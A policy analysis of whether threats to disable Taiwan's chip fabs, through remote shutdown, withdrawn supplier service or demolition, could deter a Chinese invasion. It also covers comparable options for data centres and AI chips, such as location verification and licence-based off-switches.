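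Several people close to the industry expect *q* to be low. yam News reports that Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, told the American broadcaster CBS that a war would destroy the company along with everything else. It also reports that Taiwan's economics ministry expects interrupted supplies and unstable power to paralyse the fabs quickly, even without physical damage. But the threat's effect depends on what Beijing believes, so if Chinese planners wrongly expected to get the fabs running, threatening to disable them could still discourage an invasion.

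Estimating *s* is harder. Taiwan is unlikely to keep shipping chips to a country that is invading it, so most of *s* depends on what would happen after an occupation. The MIT Center for International Studies has challenged the common assumption that trade ends when war starts, which is a reason not to set *s* at zero. The sanctions in McKinney and Harris's package lower *s*, because the more firmly Beijing expects them, the less supply destroying the fabs would remove. The penalties overlap, so their effects can't simply be added together.

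### What economists expect a war to cost

People who think that *L* is large usually cite estimates of what the world would lose without Taiwan's chips. The bleakest come from a confidential 2022 analysis for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, which the New York Times revealed in Mickle's investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. According to Newsmax's summary of the investigation, the analysis found that a cut-off would shrink American output by 11%, roughly twice the damage of the 2008 recession, and Chinese output by 16%. These estimates would be the most useful for estimating *L* because they concern the loss of chips alone, but their method is the hardest to check, and the summary doesn't describe it.

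In 2024 Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial news company, estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* describes two scenarios, a Chinese invasion that draws in the United States and a blockade that cuts Taiwan off from trade. Bloomberg's economists combined several models. To estimate the effect of missing chips, they assumed that every industry using chips would cut production in line with the shortage. This meant a 60% fall for products such as smartphones that need the most advanced processors, according to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*. To model the financial panic, they used a statistical model of how shocks spread between national economies and fed in a jump in the VIX, an index of how sharply traders expect American share prices to swing.

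The production assumption is harsh, and Bloomberg's economists call it a key uncertainty because manufacturers might find other suppliers, redesign their products or draw on stocks. The 2021 chip shortage showed on a smaller scale what happens when they can't do this quickly. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* reports that the average wait for chips rose from 12 weeks to 17 by that spring, and that carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion in sales over the year. That shortage came largely from a surge in demand that the industry had planned for badly, and chip production never stopped.

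Bloomberg Economics (2026) updated the estimate in February and modelled five possible paths, from war to rapprochement. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would now cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output. The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* puts the losses at 40% of Taiwan's output, 23% of South Korea's, 11% of China's and 6.6% of the United States'.

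These figures don't fit well with the 2022 industry analysis. Losing Taiwan's chips is only one part of a war, so it should cost less than the whole war, yet the industry analysis estimates larger losses for both China and the United States from the chips alone. That analysis may be based on the assumption that manufacturers could find fewer substitutes. Some of the gap could be due to four years of change, though American dependence on Taiwan is falling slowly. Jacobs reports that current projects should raise US chip capacity by about half by 2030, which would still leave the country with about 10% of world output.

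China would lose more of its output than the United States in both estimates, which helps McKinney's case, but neither estimate measures what the threat would add. Bloomberg's total covers a whole war, including damage that would happen even if every fab survived. The Day gives the yearly output of all the industries that use chips directly as nearly $6 trillion, so even a complete halt in those industries would account for little more than half of the $10 trillion. The rest would have to come from knock-on effects, disrupted trade, financial panic and the fighting itself. The industry analysis covers only a cut-off of chips, but a war would probably interrupt the chip supply anyway, so part of the damage it describes would happen without the threat. Both studies help to show how much China could lose, but neither gives a value for *s* in the formula.

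### Chokepoints in past crises

The estimates cover what a war would cost, but not whether such costs have ever kept a government from escalating. Pham and Scholten tried to answer that in a peer-reviewed study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). An older theory holds that countries that trade a lot fight less because war would interrupt the trade. Pham and Scholten think the kind of goods traded matters more than the amount. A conqueror can take over an oil field and pump the oil, as Japan set out to do in Southeast Asia in the Second World War, but it can't take over the production of something whose essential inputs come from several other countries.

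An earlier conference version, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023), introduced the variable meant to measure this, which is how far traded goods rely on inputs from other countries. The 2026 study uses data on all international crises and whether they escalated. It applies qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record which conditions were present in each case and look for combinations that go with a particular outcome. It also includes a detailed case study of the chip supply chain and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

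The study concludes that complex supply chains promote peace on the whole, and that moving production home can unintentionally make peace less secure. Its method, qualitative comparative analysis, identifies patterns of conditions but doesn't estimate the size of an effect, so the finding can't show how much a chokepoint reduces the risk of war. A study of crises can show what happens after a dispute flares up, but it misses any disputes that trade kept from flaring up. Countries that share complex supply chains also tend to be richer and friendlier with each other, which might explain some of the peace. Nobody has ever invaded a territory with leading-edge fabs, so the chip case can only illustrate the theory.

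In their essay, Pham and Scholten replace the silicon shield with a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. TSMC is one of the shields. The others include ASML, the German firms that supply its light sources and optics, the mostly American makers of chip-design software, and Japanese chemical companies. They argue that China would have a strong incentive to seize TSMC if the company could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, but that it lacks this incentive because a captured TSMC would still depend on all the others.

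If this is right, *q* is close to zero, and the threat to disable the fabs removes a gain that China wasn't going to get. Foreign suppliers would provide most of the deterrence by refusing to serve an occupied factory. McKinney doubts that this would last, and Pham and Scholten themselves accept that every step China takes towards self-sufficiency weakens the deterrent.

### How export controls weaken the threat

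When the United States stops China from buying Taiwan's most advanced chips, it reduces *L*, because destroying the factories would no longer deprive China of those chips. Beijing then has less to fear from the factories' destruction. The controls also give China a reason to develop its own supply, which reduces *L* further.

Suppose that *L* falls from 30 to 20 in the example where the fabs may well survive. The threat then lowers the value of invading by 8.6 instead of 11.1. The silicon shield also weakens, because China has fewer chip imports to lose in a war whether or not anyone disables the fabs. Invading is now worth 12.2 to China without the threat and 3.6 with it, so China invades either way.

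If China fails to develop substitutes, the factories become more tempting, as McKinney warned, and *F* grows. Suppose that *F* doubles to 40 while *L* stays at 20. The threat then lowers the value of invading from 19.4 to 7.2, a bigger reduction than in any of the earlier cases, but Beijing still gains by invading. McKinney is right that the controls make the threat more necessary in this case, but with these numbers they also make it insufficient, because a threat that Beijing only half believes removes only half of the larger prize.

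Pham and Scholten connect this to the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect to lose access to something they badly need, they may decide to fight for it. Export controls give leaders less reason to expect continued trade, so they could turn Beijing's dependence on Taiwan from a reason for restraint into a reason to attack.

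China hasn't ended its dependence yet. Pham and Scholten cite figures that give it about 15% of the world's high-end AI computing power, compared with 74% for the United States, although the Federal Reserve regards these data as uncertain. They also cite assessments that China won't have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030. Washington has loosened some of its controls. It lifted restrictions on chip-design software in July 2025, began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200, an AI accelerator, case by case in January 2026, and has since cleared sales to around ten Chinese companies. Every advanced chip that China buys from Taiwan adds a little to *L*, so looser controls may slightly strengthen the threat against the fabs, even if they look weak to people who want to slow China's AI development.

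Pham and Scholten recommend narrow controls on technology with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They support a TSMC fab in Arizona as a hedge, but oppose trying to rebuild the whole supply chain in the United States. They admit their advice assumes the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the coming years. Someone who expects an invasion soon might reasonably prefer strict controls now, since the military advantage would arrive in time to matter and China would have had little time to replace what it buys from Taiwan.

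## Ways to keep a captured factory from running

Pham and Scholten expect a captured TSMC to fail for lack of foreign support, while McKinney thinks an occupier would eventually manage without it. They disagree mostly about how soon a captured fab would stop and how long it would stay stopped.

The war itself could cut a fab off from supplies and staff. Foreign suppliers could refuse to provide parts and service. Someone could also shut the machines down remotely or destroy the plant. Nobody has captured an advanced fab, so the table's entries on speed and duration are rough judgments.

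| Route | How fast the fab stops | How long an occupier is shut out | Can the owners restart it later? | Who controls it | What Beijing can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies and staff run out | Quickly, if power or deliveries fail | Until power, trade and staff return | Yes | Nobody fully | Most of it, since trade data show what fabs import |
| Suppliers withdraw parts and service | Gradually, as parts wear out | Perhaps years, less if Chinese engineers find substitutes | Yes, if suppliers come back | Dutch, American and Japanese firms and their governments | That suppliers can refuse, but not that they would hold out |
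| Remote shutdown | Almost at once, if the command arrives | Not publicly known | Probably | ASML, perhaps TSMC | Very little |
| Physical destruction | Hours or days | Years | Only by rebuilding | Taiwan, or an ally with weapons in range | That the means exist, but not the will to use them |

### Running out of supplies

Besides foreign machines, software and chemicals, a fab needs raw materials, some of which come from Ukraine and from China itself, as Pham and Scholten point out.

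Two Taiwanese figures have argued that this dependence would make seizing TSMC pointless. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in his 2022 interview that the fabs need constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* quotes Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's security chief, as saying that without key components such as ASML's equipment, "there is no way TSMC can continue its production".

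Both men had reasons to play down the value of a captured TSMC, but they are probably right that its fabs would stop running. It's less clear that the fabs would stay stopped. If China won quickly, it could restore the power, reopen the ports and send its own raw materials within weeks or months. The fabs would then lack only what foreign suppliers refused to sell and the knowledge of any engineers who had left the island.

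### Evacuating the engineers

*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, by Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), explains why the engineers might matter as much as the machines. It appeared after the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denied. Gilli and colleagues argue that studying such a machine could speed up work on individual components and reveal some design choices, but couldn't provide the experience engineers gain through trial and error, the relationships with suppliers, or the ability to maintain the machine.

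They were writing about a single smuggled machine or its parts. An occupier of Taiwan would find many machines already installed and adjusted, and perhaps the people who had run them for years, some of whom also know how to maintain them. Bloomberg reported in 2024, in an article republished by TechCentral, that ASML lets certain customers, including TSMC, do some of the routine maintenance themselves. So part of the knowledge that China lacks is already in Taiwan.

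McKinney and Harris wanted a refuge for these engineers, and American officials have reportedly considered an evacuation. No government seems to have published a plan, so the public doesn't know who would go, who would pay or whether TSMC has agreed to any of it.

An evacuation of engineers would be difficult to time. If it began before any fighting, Taiwan would lose some of its most valuable workers over a crisis that might pass. Their departure could also damage morale and suggest to Beijing that Taipei expected to lose. If the government waited until the invasion, Chinese forces might already have closed the airports and ports. Some engineers would also refuse to go because of their families. Those who stayed might work for the new management, willingly or under threat.

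Even a partial evacuation could slow an occupier down. Suppliers' service staff would probably leave first, since their employers could call them home. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, ASML says its engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. TSMC's growth in Arizona has also already put some experienced people out of an invader's reach, though many of those hardest to replace are still in Taiwan.

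China's own EUV programme shows how much knowledge engineers take with them when they leave a company. Gilli and colleagues cite reports from December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype, partly by taking older machines apart.

### Withdrawing parts and service

David Sacks thinks Washington could keep captured fabs from running just by barring American companies from supporting them. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he points to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines lay down extremely thin layers of material or find tiny defects. He expects that without such companies, China could not maintain the equipment it had captured, let alone keep up with competitors elsewhere.

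The EUV machines would probably fail sooner than most of the factory's other machines. Bloomberg's sources said the EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML confirmed to The Register, a technology news site, that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance, but neither ASML nor Bloomberg's sources said how many weeks or months the machines would last.

McKinney replies that Chinese engineers would in time reach a "good enough solution". He points to what they did with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. SMIC uses them to make 7-nanometre chips by printing several patterns in turn on the same layer. Gilli and colleagues call this method inefficient, hard to scale and prone to defects. SMIC nevertheless uses it to supply Huawei with its Ascend AI chips, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

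This precedent only partly supports McKinney. Chinese engineers got more out of the DUV machines than many outsiders expected, but ASML was still servicing them. The engineers would have to run captured EUV machines, which China has never been allowed to buy, without ASML's help.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could provide a closer test. It would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to stop selling China immersion machines, the most advanced DUV machines, and to stop servicing those it already has. The bill was attached to the Senate's defence bill in late November 2026. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous writer @lithos_graphein (2026) says about 350 immersion machines are operating in China and complains that hardly anyone has asked what would become of them.

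IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) predicts that yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It gives no source for this figure, which is for DUV machines in fabs whose staff know them well. Captured EUV machines might deteriorate much faster. But if they also lasted a year or more, an occupier would have plenty of time to look for substitute parts.

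Critics of the bill expect Chinese chipmakers to take apart, modify and copy the machines that ASML stopped servicing. Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. Dassen has a commercial reason to say so, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. But the argument matters for Taiwan, because engineers who had spent years keeping several hundred DUV machines running without ASML would be better prepared to maintain captured EUV machines. If the West withdraws service now, refusing it in a war could be less effective.

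Washington could largely stop American firms from servicing a captured factory, but Sacks writes as if it could do the same for every supplier. ASML is Dutch, and the Dutch government guards its right to decide. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in June that his government opposes the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders and that Dutch officials judge each export licence application on its merits (Sjoerdsma 2026). This isn't evidence that the Dutch government would let ASML service an occupied TSMC, because it might act very differently after an invasion than it does over peacetime trade. Still, several governments would have to keep refusing service for years. China could press each of them by restricting raw materials or by punishing companies that obeyed foreign sanctions. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees this year for punishing such companies.

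### How far China's own machines have come

China has begun limited production of its own immersion DUV machines, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). The first machines were due to reach the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT in 2026. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) attributes this report to two unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had forecast commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s.

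The forecast could still be right about scale. CNews, a Russian technology site, gives the planned output as five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. China imported roughly 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. A fab also may not be able to rely on a machine once it is delivered. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says China announced a DUV machine a few years ago and he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

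The gap in EUV is much larger. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a prototype EUV light source that it says uses 90% Chinese components and produces just over 15 watts. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, a Vietnamese news report. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the real difference may be even greater, because Langdao Silex appears to measure the light where it is produced, while ASML measures it after collecting it. It also reports that the company didn't switch the source on at the exhibition.

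Langdao Silex expects to need another three to five years to commercialise the light source. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within ten years.

That doesn't refute McKinney, because an occupier would have to keep some of TSMC's EUV machines running, not build new ones, and it could use others for spare parts. Chinese firms are also learning to make more of the other equipment in a fab, which weakens Sacks's argument about American suppliers. Soha cites a Bernstein Research forecast that Chinese companies will supply 52% of China's market for wafer-making equipment in 2028, up from an estimated 28% in 2026. Much of that will probably be equipment for older processes, so the share could rise quickly while TSMC's newest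 fabs still depended on American machines.

Progress in China also reduces what China could gain by capturing TSMC. Once Chinese firms could build competitive EUV machines, they would have less use for Taiwan's. Relying on suppliers to keep a captured factory from running looks weakest in the years before then, when Chinese engineers might know enough to repair an EUV machine but not enough to build one.

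"Good enough" depends on both the delay and the quality of the restarted plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaking process loses 30% of its value each year as better ones appear. If an occupier restarts the fab after one year and gets 80% of TSMC's usable output, production is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of what it was worth at the time of capture. If the restart takes three years and reaches only half the output, production is worth 0.7³ × 0.5, or about 17%. China might value the output more, since it can't buy EUV machines and would compare the captured fab with its own DUV production. Sacks may be right that a captured TSMC would fall behind its competitors, but it could still be more advanced than anything in mainland China.

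### The reported shutdown of ASML's machines

The idea that someone could stop the machines remotely comes mainly from a single news report. On 21 May 2024 Bloomberg wrote that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the most sophisticated chipmaking machines if China invades. Its sources were people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously. According to the text that TechCentral carried:

- Two of them said that US officials had privately told Dutch and Taiwanese officials of their concern about what would happen if China attacked Taiwan.
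- Two others said that the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely.
- These two added that the Netherlands had run simulations of a possible invasion to assess the risks better.
- The sources also said that ASML can force a shutdown remotely as part of the regular servicing and updates that EUV machines need, and that this would act as a kill switch.

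ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments didn't respond.

The central claim is therefore an anonymous account of what ASML told officials. Bloomberg didn't report a test on a working machine or explain how TSMC itself could disable the machines. Its sources also didn't say whether an occupier could restart a machine after a shutdown, which matters most for how long the machines would stay disabled.

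Other outlets made the report sound more definite. Tom's Hardware called the shutdown a "remote self-destruct" in its headline and wrote that ASML had added the feature to calm American fears. Bloomberg had made neither claim. The Bangkok Post's version began by saying that plans were in place, which is a stronger claim than that a shutdown was possible. McKinney wrote that the Dutch government had "exercised" using the switch, although Bloomberg mentioned only simulations of an invasion. The report is weak evidence for his view that Taiwan and ASML had adopted a form of his proposal.

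Later reporting has made the claim more plausible without confirming it. ASML wouldn't discuss a kill switch with The Register and declined to comment to TNW. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) notes that ASML's software steers all its chip-printing machines, but considers it uncertain whether the company could switch them off. According to McKinney, Taiwan's technology minister implied shortly after taking office in May 2024 that someone could send a shutdown command over the internet.

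In 2026, ASML tried to convince Washington that none of its EUV machines had reached China. It circulated a document saying that customers were using 314 machines worldwide and had retired another 26. The document also said that ASML can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across them, according to Jacobs in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. So ASML claims to monitor its machines over a network, which a remote shutdown would probably require, though a company can monitor a machine without being able to stop it.

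The Dutch government has revealed nothing more. In his answers to parliament that July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) refused to discuss the government's contacts with individual companies. Neither ASML nor TSMC appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the shutdown since Bloomberg's report.

This secrecy makes it hard for Beijing to judge the threat. ASML could remove the doubt by demonstrating a shutdown, but Chinese engineers might then learn how to prevent or undo one. Customers elsewhere might also worry about depending on machines that a foreign company, or a hacker using the same means, could stop.

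Even a shutdown that worked perfectly would leave much of TSMC running. Bloomberg's sources described it only for EUV machines, and many of TSMC's fabs make less advanced chips without them. An occupier could keep using those fabs until supplies or spare parts ran out. China already makes chips down to 7 nanometres with DUV machines, so the shutdown would mainly deny China production that it can't match at home. Even if nobody ever managed to restart the EUV machines, Chinese engineers could study them, so a shutdown would do less than destroying the machines to keep EUV technology from China.

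### If China cuts the cables

A remote command needs a connection, and McKinney worries that China would cut it first. When he wrote in December 2024, fifteen fibre-optic cables linked Taiwan to the internet. Chinese vessels had already severed the two cables to Matsu, Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast. He writes that this happened "accidentally", in quotation marks. Before an invasion, China could combine cable-cutting with cyberattacks and jamming.

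Satellites could carry the command instead, but McKinney considered Taiwan's arrangements inadequate. Taiwan was getting capacity from OneWeb, whose satellites can't relay messages to one another as those of SpaceX's Starlink and Amazon's Project Kuiper can. He thought this made OneWeb easier to jam than the other two, and he wanted Taiwan to get access to one of them soon.

ASML would presumably notice if it lost contact with the machines in Taiwan, but by then it might be too late to send a shutdown command. The defenders could avoid this by giving the order before China cut the cables, while the invasion was still only a forecast. If the forecast proved wrong, they would have needlessly stopped a large part of the world's advanced chip production. A shutdown that ASML could reverse would make that mistake much less damaging than demolition would, but an occupier might also be able to reverse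 it.

A machine could instead require regular permission to keep running, so that cutting the cables would stop it. Nobody has reported that ASML's machines work like this. With such a design, an earthquake or an ordinary cable fault could also halt production, and China could stop Taiwan's fabs at any time by cutting the cables, without landing troops. Similar proposals for disabling AI chips carry the same risk.

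TSMC's staff could switch off equipment in their own building without an international cable. This would avoid McKinney's problem, but it would return the decision to people in Taiwan, possibly with Chinese troops nearby. It would also lose the credibility that he thinks Dutch involvement adds.

### Destroying the plant

Physical destruction doesn't depend on a foreign supplier's resolve. People in Taiwan could carry it out, or an ally could attack from outside if its weapons could get through. Beijing can't inspect any preparations, but it would doubt whether anyone would give the order, not whether bombs or explosives can wreck a fab.

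Demolition would also destroy equipment that an EUV shutdown would leave working, and it would leave much less for Chinese engineers to study. But TSMC's staff would still have their expertise. If they remained in Taiwan, an occupier could put them to work in a fab on the mainland, though without EUV machines they could use only part of their experience there.

If Taiwan destroyed its chipmaking machines, it would bear the full loss even if it won the war. If its engineers survived, rebuilding might take less than the five to seven years that TSMC needs for a new process, but replacing the machines would be slow. ASML had produced only 340 EUV machines by mid-2026, according to The Economist, and TSMC has bought more of them than any other chipmaker. Each sells for more than €200 million, and TSMC would compete for new ones with every other maker of advanced chips.

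Taiwan could try to postpone that loss by shutting the machines down first and destroying them only if Chinese forces were about to take the fab. This would preserve the fabs if the invasion failed early. But it would leave the irreversible decision to the most chaotic part of the war, when the people with the authority to make it might have lost contact with the fabs. Once Chinese troops held a fab, the staff could no longer destroy it, and an ally that attacked it might kill the engineers inside.

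## Disabling data centres and AI chips before they are seized

An invading army, a host government or coup leaders could seize a data centre, and its owner would have to decide whether to disable it first. The reasoning about fabs only partly applies, because some of the things a captor might want are far cheaper for the owner to deny than others.

| What the captor gains | How the owner could deny it | What that costs the owner | Would it work today? |
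|---|---|---|---|
| Models and data | Erase them, or delete the keys that unlock them | Little, if copies exist elsewhere | Probably, if the owner acts in time |
| The service | Close accounts and move customers to other sites | Lost revenue and angry customers | Yes, but the captor could run its own service on the machines |
| The chips | Stop them remotely, or damage them on site | The price of the chips and the wait for new ones | Apparently not remotely; damage needs people on site |

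No government or company appears to have publicly declared that it would disable a data centre to keep a captor from using it. The public proposals are about smuggled chips, stolen models and treaties to limit AI development, though some of the same tools could serve this purpose.

### How far the comparison with fabs goes

The threat to disable TSMC's factories is partly a threat of punishment, because China depends on Taiwan's chips. A single data centre is rarely a chokepoint like TSMC, because its owner can move work to other sites and order new chips, and an invader may never have used the service. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls the comparison with Taiwan useful but imperfect, since AI infrastructure is unlikely to become as concentrated as chipmaking. But it warns that the United States might take on new defence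 commitments if training centres that are slow to rebuild were clustered abroad.

A threat to disable a data centre therefore works mostly through denial of gains, and its effect depends on who would seize the centre. An invader wants a whole country, and one data centre adds little to the value of that. In the first section's formula, *G* is tiny compared with *V*, so the threat would almost never change a decision to invade. A host government already has the country, so the centre is all it would gain, and making the centre less valuable could change the government's mind.

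### Erasing models and withdrawing the service

A developer loses almost nothing by erasing a model if a copy is safe abroad, so a threat to erase it is much easier to believe than a threat to demolish a fab. If the model in the threatened centre is encrypted, deleting the key is enough to make it unreadable.

A model is harder to protect while it is running, because the chips need a readable version of it, and troops who arrive then might find that version. Protected computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the model only inside a sealed area of the chip that even the machine's owner can't read. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's H100 accelerator has this feature, but that current versions don't support jobs spread over several chips, as the training of the largest models requires. Researchers have also repeatedly broken similar protection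 on Intel's processors, and a government that had seized the machines could keep trying to break theirs for months.

The captor might also have copied the model before sending any troops, in which case erasing the original would not remove the copy. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services and insiders among the threats to overseas data centres. Even if the erasure succeeds, the captor can run any model whose developer has published the weights.

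Withdrawing the service is simpler. Ansari notes that cloud companies already routinely suspend customers' accounts, but this has no effect on someone who controls the machines directly. Cutting the power would stop the machines only until the captor restored it, and could also do wider harm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers emergency shutdowns under a treaty, warns against unplugging a whole data centre if it also does important work unrelated to AI. In a seized centre, that work might include storing local hospitals' records.

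### Chips that report their location

The best-developed proposals are for checking where chips are. A trusted server at a known location sends a challenge to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in China.

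Engineers have demonstrated this on H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ansari considers the software version achievable in the near term and cites an estimate that setting it up and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

Location checks were designed to catch smugglers, and they are much less useful against a seizure. If a host government seizes a data centre and leaves the chips in place, every chip will still pass the check. The check would show a problem only if the new owner moved or disconnected the chips, and even then it wouldn't stop them working.

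Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software monitors AI chips but can't disable them, Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. It only reads data from the servers and passes it to Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers install and manage the software themselves, so a captor could presumably remove it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI computing) outside the United States must install it. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

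### Chips that need permission to run

To be stopped after capture, a chip would have to work more like the machine described in the previous section, which runs only while it keeps receiving permission. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of tiny circuits into each AI chip, each controlling an essential part of its work. He prefers this to an off signal because nobody can reliably send one to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

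Each circuit holds an allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A digitally signed licence tops it up, and every operation uses some of it. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

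Such licences would work well against a seizure. A captor could use whatever allowance remained, but couldn't get more computing out of it by running the chips slowly. If it unplugged the chips to ship them elsewhere, they would restart with no allowance. But the owner would have to choose the size of each licence carefully, because a month's allowance would give a captor up to a month of normal use, while with an hour's allowance a broken cable could stop the whole centre.

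No chip with a built-in off-switch exists. Ansari classes these switches as technically plausible but without working prototypes, and cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. A centre that opens today would probably have replaced much of its hardware by then.

Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give one country the power to switch off their chips. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to agree first, but nobody has worked out the details, and governments that had to confer during a coup might decide too late.

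### What Congress has proposed

American lawmakers have moved away from remote shutdown. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* mentions a 2025 proposal to restrict whether a chip could start up at all. The Chip Security Act, the main bill on the subject, has always been milder. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August required every exported AI chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 did not require companies to use location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

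The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a longer text in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let exporters comply through on-site audits or statements from a trusted operator instead of electronic location checks. It states that nothing in it directs the commerce secretary to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The text also rules out mandatory location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

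The bill was close to becoming law by early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let it into the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that his was the last approval needed. Congress still had to release and pass the final text. Eastland's sources described the late changes as minimal, so the law will probably not require an off-switch.

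Two related bills are in the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and try to stop Chinese firms from remotely using advanced chips located in other countries. The softened MATCH Act would let ASML and others keep servicing restricted chipmaking machines in China with American permission.

### Objections from Nvidia and China

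In August 2025, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips have no kill switches and never should. He argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and that customers would lose trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. He also pointed out that Nvidia's chips run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar.

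Some of Reber's argument doesn't apply to a deterrent. He objects to secret backdoors, whereas a threat works only if the other side knows about it. Lawmakers could also limit a switch to data-centre chips, as Huizenga's text already does for its security requirements. But his main point still applies. Whoever stole or misused the power to issue licences could stop chips all over the world. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign buyers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off.

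China's reaction suggests that this worry is realistic. In the summer of 2025, after Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that regulators were concerned about "tracking and positioning". Nvidia says these features don't exist, and China was buying the chips legally. Beijing has said much less about the 2026 bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman only on spying allegations involving Nvidia, which he rejected.

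A real off-switch might therefore drive cautious governments towards Chinese chips long before it deterred anyone from seizing American ones.

### What the Gulf agreements say

The largest test of trust in a host government is in Abu Dhabi, where American companies and the Emirati firm G42 are developing a five-gigawatt AI campus. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says G42 will build the campus, American companies will help operate it, and only large American cloud companies and other approved providers will have access to its computing power. The published agreement, the department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is short and promises "robust US security standards" and a joint working group.

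Emirati officials have described the safeguards in more detail. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* promises regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, G42 is testing a system that shows American officials in real time who is using American chips in the UAE. An agreement between Microsoft and G42 also sets binding rules on cybersecurity and export controls. The US government was satisfied enough to move the UAE into a more trusted export category in July 2026.

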